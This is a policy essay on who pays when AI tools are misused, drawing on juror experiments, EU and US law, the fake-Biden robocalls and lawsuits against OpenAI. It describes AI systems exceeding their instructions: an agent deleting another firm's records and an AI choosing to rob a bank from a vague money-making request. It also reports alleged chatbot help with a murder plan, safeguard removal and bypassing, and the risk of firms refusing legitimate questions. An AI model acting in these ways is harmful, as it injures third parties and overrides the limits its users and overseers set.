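Some precautions are harder to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that removing text about biological hazards from a model's training data made it more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as safeguards added after training did. Filtering training data is less useful for voice cloning, because honest customers want the same ability that makes the model dangerous. The developer's main precaution for such a model is deciding whether and how to release it.

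The law could make whoever modifies a model responsible for it. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the legal role of provider, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the rule as applying to high-risk systems and argues more generally that liability should fall on whoever controls the part that failed. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that removing safeguards takes so little computing power that it would fall below any threshold for a significant modification. The person who removed them may also be anonymous, and the service running the modified model may be small or abroad.

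The original developer may then be the only party a victim can sue. Making it pay for everything would not prevent fraud after the release, but the prospect of paying would affect whether it released the model. That prospect could also discourage releases that do more good than harm, since the developer captures little of the value that others get from open models through private use, independent auditing and adaptation to neglected languages. Under a negligence rule, a court could ask whether the developer had tested what the model could do with its safeguards removed, and whether hosting the model instead of releasing it would have kept most of the benefits.

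### Colorado's rule

Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers, though for discrimination rather than misuse. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces the state's 2024 AI act, which had no such liability rules, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

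When someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, the court must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The act creates no new joint and several liability, so a victim may have to bear the share of a firm that cannot pay, unless existing law provides otherwise. Relative fault is better than a fixed split because a careful firm should bear none of the liability. If both firms are careless, though, each bears only part of the loss.

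The act also voids contract terms that indemnify a developer or deployer for its own discrimination. A developer therefore cannot use its terms to make a small employer pay for a biased system. Firms can still buy insurance, and a developer that gave deployers the documentation the act requires can still be indemnified if a deployer used its system in a way the developer had not intended.

A developer is liable under these provisions only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. That makes sense for hiring software, where an employer that ignores the instructions is usually better placed to avoid the harm. A similar rule would work badly for fraud. No developer markets a voice model for defrauding people, so the developer would not be liable for nearly all misuse, even if a simple refusal by the model would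 have stopped it.

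## Whom do people blame when a user and an AI firm are both involved?

When a rule divides damages by fault, a jury often sets the percentages in American civil trials. The percentages matter most when one defendant cannot pay. Under proportionate liability, a victim who has lost $100,000 recovers $10,000 less each time jurors shift ten percentage points of fault from a solvent firm to a user who cannot pay.

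### An experiment with mock jurors

Jurors may also want to blame the AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a November 2026 paper by Tin Trung Nguyen and colleagues, examines what happens to that blame. The researchers recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and taught them what counts as legal fault. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases in which somebody lost $100,000 and sued both the AI system's user and the firm that had built and deployed it.

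- A fan made fake recordings of an influencer pleading for rescue from kidnappers, and a stranger used one to trick her husband.
- A man gave his friend an AI diet plan and added his own advice to fast, which damaged the friend's kidneys.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
- An AI agent asked to speed up a restaurant's website deleted another business's records from a shared server.

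In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the firm and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the last phase, participants learned how the law converts percentages of fault into damages and answered again, with a calculator showing what each defendant would owe.

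Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the system more often when it had done the damage itself, in 40% of verdicts on the novel and 37% on the deleted records, compared with 16% on the fake kidnapping.

### Where the AI system's share went

Three participants initially divided the blame for the leaked novel in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the firm, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. After learning that the system could not be at fault, they disagreed.

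| Second verdict | Victim | Firm | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm takes the AI system's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Every share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The victim and user gain, and the firm's share falls | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Nguyen and colleagues use the top two rows as yardsticks for what they call *blame leakage*. *Absolute* leakage occurs when the firm does not take on the AI system's whole share, so that some of it ends up with the victim or the user. *Proportional* leakage occurs when the victim or user ends up with more than simple rescaling would give them. If a party had *s* percent and the AI system had *a* percent, rescaling gives that party

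100 × *s* / (100 − *a*)

which for the victim is 100 × 10/85, or 11.8%. The participant in the bottom row therefore moved 15 points to the victim on the absolute measure and about 13 on the proportional one.

Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system (73%). Of those 71, the blame went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

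The 73% figure depends on the assumption that the firm should answer for everything its system does. That is reasonable if the law treats the system as the firm's employee or product, but nobody had told the participants that. Someone who removes the AI system and keeps the other shares in proportion is not trying to spare the firm. The 27% figure is therefore the better measure of any tendency to favour firms, though some of it may come from participants changing their minds for other reasons, since no comparison group reconsidered its verdicts without the news about the AI system.

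The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. No user in the four cases meant any harm. The only criminal was the stranger in the kidnapping case, and participants could not assign him any fault. None of the cases included a separate developer. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract, which is optimistic when many small services rent one model.

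### When the user means harm

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested a case of deliberate misuse. Their British and American participants read about Henry Brown, who told an AI system to make money by breaking into accounts at a bank. The developer had discovered that the system could suggest such attacks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave Brown an average blame rating of 88, the developer 78 and the AI system 49.

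If a jury divided fault in that ratio and left out the AI system, Brown would bear 53% and the developer 47%. The voice-cloning example gave the fraudsters 90%, so it may understate what a careless firm would pay under proportionate liability. But people who can give everyone a high rating may blame the user more when the shares have to add up to 100%. The experiment also did not test a careful developer.

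Blaming the developer did not excuse Brown. His blame averaged 87 in a version of the story that left the developer out. But when he had only asked the system to "generate money quickly" and it chose to rob the bank, his blame averaged 50 without a developer in the story and 36 with a careless one. A criminal with a capable AI agent might therefore be blamed less if he keeps his instructions vague and denies that he wanted a crime.

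Whether blaming the AI system reduces the blame on the firm seems to depend on how researchers ask the question. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people divided responsibility for incidents such as a photo app labelling Black people as gorillas. They gave the AI system 8% on average. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI system gave it more responsibility and the company less, although this was only a correlation. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 1,153 participants across three studies rated each party separately, and blaming the AI system did not reduce the blame on its developer. A jury whose percentages must add up is closer to Joo's participants, so blaming the AI system probably does pose a risk to victims, though a modest one.

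### Do people charge firms more because they are rich?

Other evidence suggests that people judge firms harshly. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, 572 people read about 37 harms caused by machines and said how much users and developers should pay. They held both responsible but expected developers to pay more.

One explanation is that people make firms pay because firms can afford it. In an experiment by Hans and Ermann (1989), described by Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026), mock jurors awarded more for a plaintiff's injuries when the defendant was a corporation than when the defendant was an individual, and they thought the corporation had more money. But corporations differ from individuals in more than wealth, so this comparison cannot show that wealth caused the larger awards. *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* points out that real verdicts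 are even harder to interpret, because the cases brought against corporations differ from those brought against individuals.

Hans (1996), in *Contested Role of the Civil Jury in Business Litigation*, drew on juror interviews, a mock-jury study and an opinion survey. She found that jurors were suspicious of people who sued businesses, and concluded that the deep-pockets criticism appeared to be unfounded. In a later book, she found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

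The two explanations have different consequences for deterrence. If jurors made firms pay for being rich, liability would do little to encourage precautions, because a firm would pay however careful it was. If jurors expect more care from firms, a firm can avoid paying by being more careful.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a *moral crumple zone*, in which a human operator with limited control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

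One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but they had no direct reading of the water level in the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers mostly blamed human error. Elish tells a similar story about Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors froze and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying without it.

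She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which in the 1980s gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered none. The public learned of the overdoses only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they do not show how common crumple zones are.

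A fraudster who clones a voice is not in a moral crumple zone, because he had full control and intended the harm. The idea applies better to honest people near the misuse, such as a customer whose account was stolen. It may also extend to victims, although Elish wrote about operators. For example, people might blame the husband in the kidnapping case for not phoning his wife before he paid. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who watched an AI system behave badly often faulted the person for not walking away.

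### Should a careless AI firm answer for the whole loss?

Nguyen and colleagues propose that American legislatures apply joint and several liability to parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm. A victim's own share of fault would still reduce her award. Nevada and Oregon already apply joint and several liability, as an exception, in some pollution cases.

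As worded, the exception covers only unintentional acts, so it would not help a victim of deliberate fraud. It also leaves out a developer that only rents its model to others. To cover misuse, a legislature would have to make a careless firm jointly liable with a deliberate wrongdoer.

The table applies such a rule to the three verdicts on the novel, assuming that the user has no money. It also shows a compromise called *reallocation*, which some American courts and statutes use. The court divides the share that a defendant cannot pay among the other parties at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault.

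| Victim, firm and user | Firm pays if liability is proportionate | Firm pays with reallocation | Firm pays if liability is joint and several |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $84,600 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $79,700 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $54,500 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability fully protects the victim when blame shifts to the user, as long as the firm can pay. It does not protect her when blame shifts to her, which leaves her $15,000 worse off in the bottom row than in the top one. Some states bar a victim who is at least half at fault from recovering anything. Participants put 64% of the fault on the victim in the diet case, so joint and several liability would not have helped him in those states. It also doesn't help when jurors find the firm not at fault, as most did in the kidnapping case, where no evidence showed that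 the scammer had used a recording made with the firm's tool. Many victims of voice cloning would also lack such evidence.

The rule could weaken users' incentives, because a user would usually pay only if the firm sued him. This makes almost no difference to a fraudster who expects to lose $100. A careless business with money still has to worry, since the firm has good reason to recover the business's share. The users most likely to avoid paying are careless ones who owe too little to be worth suing. Under reallocation, the user pays first, and the firm takes on part of his share only if a court finds that he cannot pay.

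The last phase of the experiment produced little evidence that jurors invent fault in a rich firm so that a sympathetic victim can be paid. It tested whether participants changed their verdicts to get around four legal rules that make payments jump at a certain percentage of fault. After participants learned of such a rule, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed that percentage, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that never heard of it. For joint and several liability, 58 verdicts began with the firm at zero fault, and only two participants then gave it any.

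This is encouraging, but the researchers had reminded participants of their previous percentages, and people like to be consistent. A jury that knows the rule before it first sets the percentages might respond more to it. Best and Donohue (2012), whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that real juries were less likely to assign victims more than 50% of the blame in states where doing so would leave the victims without compensation, although other differences between the states might explain this.

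Few participants raised the firm's share above zero, but even a small increase can cost the firm a lot. One participant raised it from zero to 10% in the kidnapping case, and the victim's share to 10% as well. If the user had no money, joint and several liability would make the firm pay $90,000 for a scam that nobody had linked to its product. Jurors' percentages are also imprecise. When participants described two parties' conduct in the same terms, they put the two shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. Under proportionate liability, such an error changes the firm's payment proportionately, but under joint and several liability, a mistaken 1% can cost the firm nearly as much as a mistaken 50%. A firm that feared such mistakes might turn away more honest customers.

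Some states limit this risk by making a defendant liable for the whole award only if it bears at least 51% of the fault. That rule would rarely help victims of misuse, because jurors would usually put most of the fault on the deliberate wrongdoer. The threshold also gives jurors a number to aim for. One participant raised a firm's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the firm had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the case description included no such promise.

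Under reallocation, the firm in the kidnapping verdict would pay $50,000 instead of $90,000, because the victim would cover part of the fraudster's unpaid share. But reallocation reduces what the firm pays only when the victim is partly at fault. If the jury blames only the fraudster and the firm, and the fraudster cannot pay, the firm pays everything under either rule.

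## Whom do current laws and lawsuits target?

Most laws that cover AI misuse target the user, because fraud, blackmail and hacking were crimes long before AI could help commit them. Laws aimed at services are newer and mostly concern sexual images. Developers have so far faced duties to manage risk and a growing number of lawsuits, but few penalties for what their users did.

### Users

A fraudster commits the same crime whether he imitates a voice himself or has software do it. In the United States, each count of wire fraud, which covers cheating someone by telephone or online, carries up to 20 years in prison. That is already four times the five-year term calculated for the hypothetical voice-cloning fraudster, so a longer maximum would probably add little.

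Prosecutors do best when offenders work together in one place or deal with strangers. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people on suspicion of running a romance scam that used AI-altered faces on video calls and took about $46 million. The same month, an English court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years for crimes that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. He made images for paying customers, and an undercover officer caught him in a chat room. His sentence also covered encouraging other men to rape children, so it is a poor guide to the sentence he would have received for the images alone.

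The law is less settled when no real child is involved. Federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg in 2024 with using an image generator to make obscene pictures of invented children and sending some to a teenager. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the pictures, because the US Constitution protects possession of obscene material at home, but let the other charges stand. The government appealed.

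The main federal law on intimate images of real people is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025. Knowingly publishing an intimate image of an adult without consent carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor carries up to three. The crime is publishing such an image or threatening to, so someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not break this law.

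Sexual deepfake offenders are often easier to identify than fraudsters, because many of them know the victim. South Korean police arrested about 680 people over sexual deepfakes in 2024, roughly four in five of them teenagers. That suggests the chance of being caught can be fairly high if police make these cases a priority, though we can't tell from arrests alone how many offenders escaped.

Firms can also sue users themselves. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get into its AI image service, bypassing the safeguards and selling access to others. It said the buyers made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued under hacking, copyright and racketeering laws. It did not know the defendants' names at first, and a court order let it seize a website the group used. In February it named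 four men, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said that some suspected members had emailed its lawyers to blame one another.

A suit like this can disrupt a group quickly, without waiting for the police, but collecting damages from a man in Iran is harder. The firm also had its own reason to sue, because the group was stealing from its customers. A voice-cloning service has less reason to sue fraudsters who are paying customers.

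### Services

Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required websites and apps that host user posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. A host that removes images promptly when asked owes no penalty, however many its users post. The duty begins only after publication and does little about the tool that made the image.

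Prosecutors and firms have used older laws against the tools' operators. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, under California's law against unfair business practices. By mid-2025 his office reported that ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving Californians, and that one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that it accused of repeatedly evading its ban on advertisements for such apps. Like booter operators, operators of this kind have little lawful business to protect and can reopen under another name.

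The Grok case is the main test of what regulators can do to a large firm. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. Both regulators are examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content on its network. Opening an investigation does not mean a regulator has found that X broke the law.

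Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the Commission can fine it up to 6%. The Commission fined X €120 million under the same EU law in December 2025 over matters unrelated to Grok's images, including X's paid verification badges.

In February 2026 Ofcom said it could not investigate the making of illegal images in Grok's separate app, because the British law does not cover every chatbot. Users who switched to the app from the X account therefore left a service that Ofcom could fine for such images for one that it could not.

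### Developers

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the makers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include misuse, and report serious incidents. They can be fined for neglecting these duties even if nobody has been hurt, but a developer that meets them owes no fine when a user causes serious harm. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use it.

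The second route is compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. When a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. The manufacturer pays the victim in full and can then try to recover money from the hacker. If several firms are liable, such as a service provider and the maker of a defective component, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them.

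For victims, this avoids the main weakness of proportionate liability in misuse cases, and total liability has no cap. But the victim still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect given its foreseeable uses. Nobody has yet litigated whether a voice model that reads out any ransom script is defective, and a court could decide either way.

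The larger obstacle is that the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A woman who develops diagnosed depression after someone circulates a fake nude of her might have a claim under the directive, but someone tricked by a cloned voice into sending $10,000 does not. The fraud victim would have to rely on her own country's fault-based law, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made such claims easier to prove against AI firms. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product.

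### The fake-Biden robocalls

One American case has gone through almost the whole legal system. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, reconstructed the events from emails, phone records and an interview with the organiser, political consultant Steve Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer sent a script to an acquaintance, a street magician, on 20 January 2024, three days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. The acquaintance used ElevenLabs's website that same day to produce the message in Joe Biden's voice, for $150. The message told Democrats to "save" their vote for November.

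Kramer took the caller ID number from the public filings of a group that was urging people to write in Biden's name, so that the calls seemed to come from a local Democrat. The next evening Voice Broadcasting, a calling company, placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of a related firm, Life Corporation.

The telephone carrier Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of the calls onto the network. American carriers must sign calls with a grade showing how sure they are that the caller may use the number displayed. The FCC's *Order* (2024) settling its case against Lingo records that the company gave all 3,978 the top grade, which requires a verified link between the customer and the number. Lingo had relied on Life's promise to check its own customers, earlier research into Life, and 16 years of doing business with it. It did not separately check whether Life's customers were allowed to use the number.

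Phone company records led from the calls back through Lingo and Life to Voice Broadcasting and its client, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had disguised the number. Life answered a subpoena on 7 February, more than two weeks before the magician told his story to the press. On 6 February, the FCC had ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal calls and told every other American carrier that it could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours, which would come close to shutting the company down.

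The FCC then proposed fines for both Kramer and Lingo, with very different results. In a statement published with the proposals, an FCC official argued that Lingo could have limited the damage if it had not "rubber stamped" so many calls.

| Party | Part in the scheme | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steve Kramer | Planned and commissioned the calls | $6 million FCC fine; acquitted of 22 criminal charges; ordered to pay three voters $22,500; nationwide injunction |
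| Lingo Telecom | Carried 3,978 calls | Agreed to pay $1 million and follow a compliance plan; dropped from the voters' suit |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed the calls | Agreed to a compliance plan to settle the voters' suit |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice-cloning tool | Not among those the FCC fined or the voters sued |

The FCC verified 3,000 of Kramer's calls, fined him $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because his conduct was so serious. It did not base the fine on harm or on the chance of catching him. The fine comes to about $626 for each of the 9,581 calls. Kramer sent no substantive reply.

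In the criminal case, a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. He had faced decades in prison. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but testified that he meant them as a warning about AI. He also argued that the state's voter-suppression law did not apply, because the primary was only a straw poll that the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned. Juries don't give reasons for acquitting, so we don't know which argument persuaded this one.

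Kramer lost the civil case. The League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, sued in March 2024 with three people who had received the call. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the acquittal did not block the suit, because the voters relied on different statutes and needed to show only that their account was more likely true than not. Each voter was entitled to $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under two state election laws, and the judge recommended tripling the sum because Kramer had acted knowingly. The final order, in November 2025, awarded each voter $7,500.

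None of the three claimants had been fooled, and all of them voted. If each of the 9,581 calls had led to a claim of that size, damages would have totaled about $72 million. Because only three people made claims, the damages were a tiny fraction of the fine.

Kramer has refused to pay anything, including the FCC's $6 million fine. He told reporters that he had ignored the suit because a jury had already acquitted him (Insurance Journal, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such fines against two phone companies, partly because, as Chief Justice Roberts put it, the orders "did not create an obligation to pay" (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court upholds FCC’s ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon*). On that reasoning, Kramer does not yet owe the fine. To collect it, the government would have to sue him, and he could ask for a jury.

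Kramer was caught almost at once, but the process failed in the later steps that Nagin described, between arrest and an actual penalty. Lingo, the carrier, had done far less wrong, yet within seven months it agreed to pay. It had a business to protect, and its settlement included a promise that the FCC would not use the facts of the case to question its fitness to hold a licence. Kramer had no licence to lose, although the injunction now bars him from repeating the scheme, and a court can punish him if he defies it.

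The case also shows why an enforcer may choose one gatekeeper over another. ElevenLabs was closer to the deception than Lingo, since its software produced the false voice. But carriers had been specifically required to verify caller ID since 2021, while in January 2024 no equivalent federal rule required voice-cloning services to check that a speaker had consented. The FCC could therefore fine Lingo for breaking a clear rule without showing that Lingo knew about the fake message.

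### Bills in the United States

The rules for AI firms that Congress is debating are partly a response to hacking incidents in which no user had asked for an attack, but they would also cover misuse. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

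Hawley had described his plan two days earlier. It would make firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and the criminal penalties for hacking would clearly apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

Holding each party responsible for its own conduct avoids having to divide a single liability between them. But "reckless" normally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A developer that never thought to test whether its agent would help a burglar break into a bank might be negligent without being reckless. These descriptions also leave unclear how the bill would treat a firm that rents a model and offers it to the public, since such a firm neither trained the agent nor gave it the harmful instruction.

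At the hearing on the plan, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead. Intent is less of an obstacle in cases of deliberate misuse, because the user has it. Proving that the developer shared that intent would be nearly impossible, so a prosecutor could usually charge only the user.

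Separate Senate talks concern only the largest risks. Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a *duty of care*, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators had published no text and that the draft would override state AI laws. Voice-cloning fraud would fall well outside a duty limited to catastrophes. If the override were broad, the law could leave fraud victims with fewer claims than they have now.

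In October a House Democrat circulated a draft proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Other proposals would protect developers. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in the spring would shield developers of advanced models from liability for mass deaths or damage above $1 billion if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

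The White House's recommendation attaches no condition, so a developer could skip a cheap precaution and still owe nothing under state law when a user exploited the gap. The Illinois bill does set a condition, as a safe harbour should, but publishing a report is much less than taking reasonable care. The bill also covers only harms so large that the developer might be unable to pay for them anyway.

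Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a law imposing heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The law's effects would depend largely on what counts as taking part. A chatbot that tells a burglar a building's opening hours has helped him in some sense, and a company that feared a heavy fine for such help would refuse many legitimate questions.

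### Lawsuits against developers

Uthmeier is also suing OpenAI, which he accuses of facilitating the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue the company. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) summarises the 83-page complaint, in which the state alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe, helped to bring about mass shootings and led some users to kill themselves. The state also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

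Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that the company misled the public, and parents in particular, by presenting its products as safe. The examples of harm include assisting with violence. Because the alleged wrong is the company's own statement, the states don't have to prove that the company is responsible for a user's crime, which is difficult in most misuse cases. However, a company can comply with a penalty for false advertising either by making its product safer or by promising less.

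Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a private lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November 2026 concerning a woman in North Carolina. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fed her delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. Like Florida's allegations, these are one side's claims.

If a jury accepted the allegations, it would still have to decide how much of the fault was the woman's. Unlike the voice-cloning example, this claim alleges that the system helped to create the harmful purpose. The woman may therefore be less like a fraudster who arrives with a plan than like Elish's operators, who had less control than they seemed to have. A court could hold OpenAI liable on those facts without deciding anything about users who know exactly what they want.

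Developers have also lost part of a defence that protected earlier internet firms. Section 230, the 1996 statute that superseded the Prodigy decision, shields a website from liability for what its users post. According to Stan, courts have rejected it as a defence for chatbots, whose words come from the company's own system. That only allows a case to continue, and the plaintiff still has to prove a defect or carelessness and show that it caused the harm. More than 20 suits against OpenAI were pending by June.

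Lawsuits may also discourage openness. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies which warn most honestly about their products create the best evidence that they foresaw the danger. They expect company lawyers to press for less candour. Similarly, a firm may avoid monitoring because it would be liable for what it found. The companies can answer that their warnings, and the accompanying safeguards, are evidence of care.

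### Certainty and severity compared

The table describes a typical case under each rule. The maximum sanctions come from the laws, except in the rows on the robocalls and American lawsuits. The certainty ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured the chance of a sanction under most of these rules.

| Rule | Party it reaches | Likely certainty | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US wire fraud law | Users | Low for anonymous users, very low for those abroad | Up to 20 years in prison per count |
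| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | Users who publish or threaten to publish images | Moderate if the victim knows the offender, otherwise low | Up to two years, or three if the image shows a minor |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Sites that host images | Fairly high for large American sites, low for offshore ones | More than $50,000 per violation |
| Suits against "nudify" sites | Services built for misuse | Moderate, but operators can reopen | $100,000 in the one settlement described here |
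| British and EU online safety laws | Large platforms such as X | Moderate, after a long investigation | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue in Britain and 6% in the EU |
| US caller ID rules | Phone carriers | High once investigators trace a call | $1 million for Lingo |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Unknown, as fining powers began in August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is greater |
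| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, including software | Low for now, and zero for purely financial fraud | The victim's whole loss, with no cap |
| US lawsuits over users' crimes | Developers, mainly OpenAI so far | Unknown until courts rule | Potentially billions of dollars |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | None unless Congress passes it | Civil and criminal liability |
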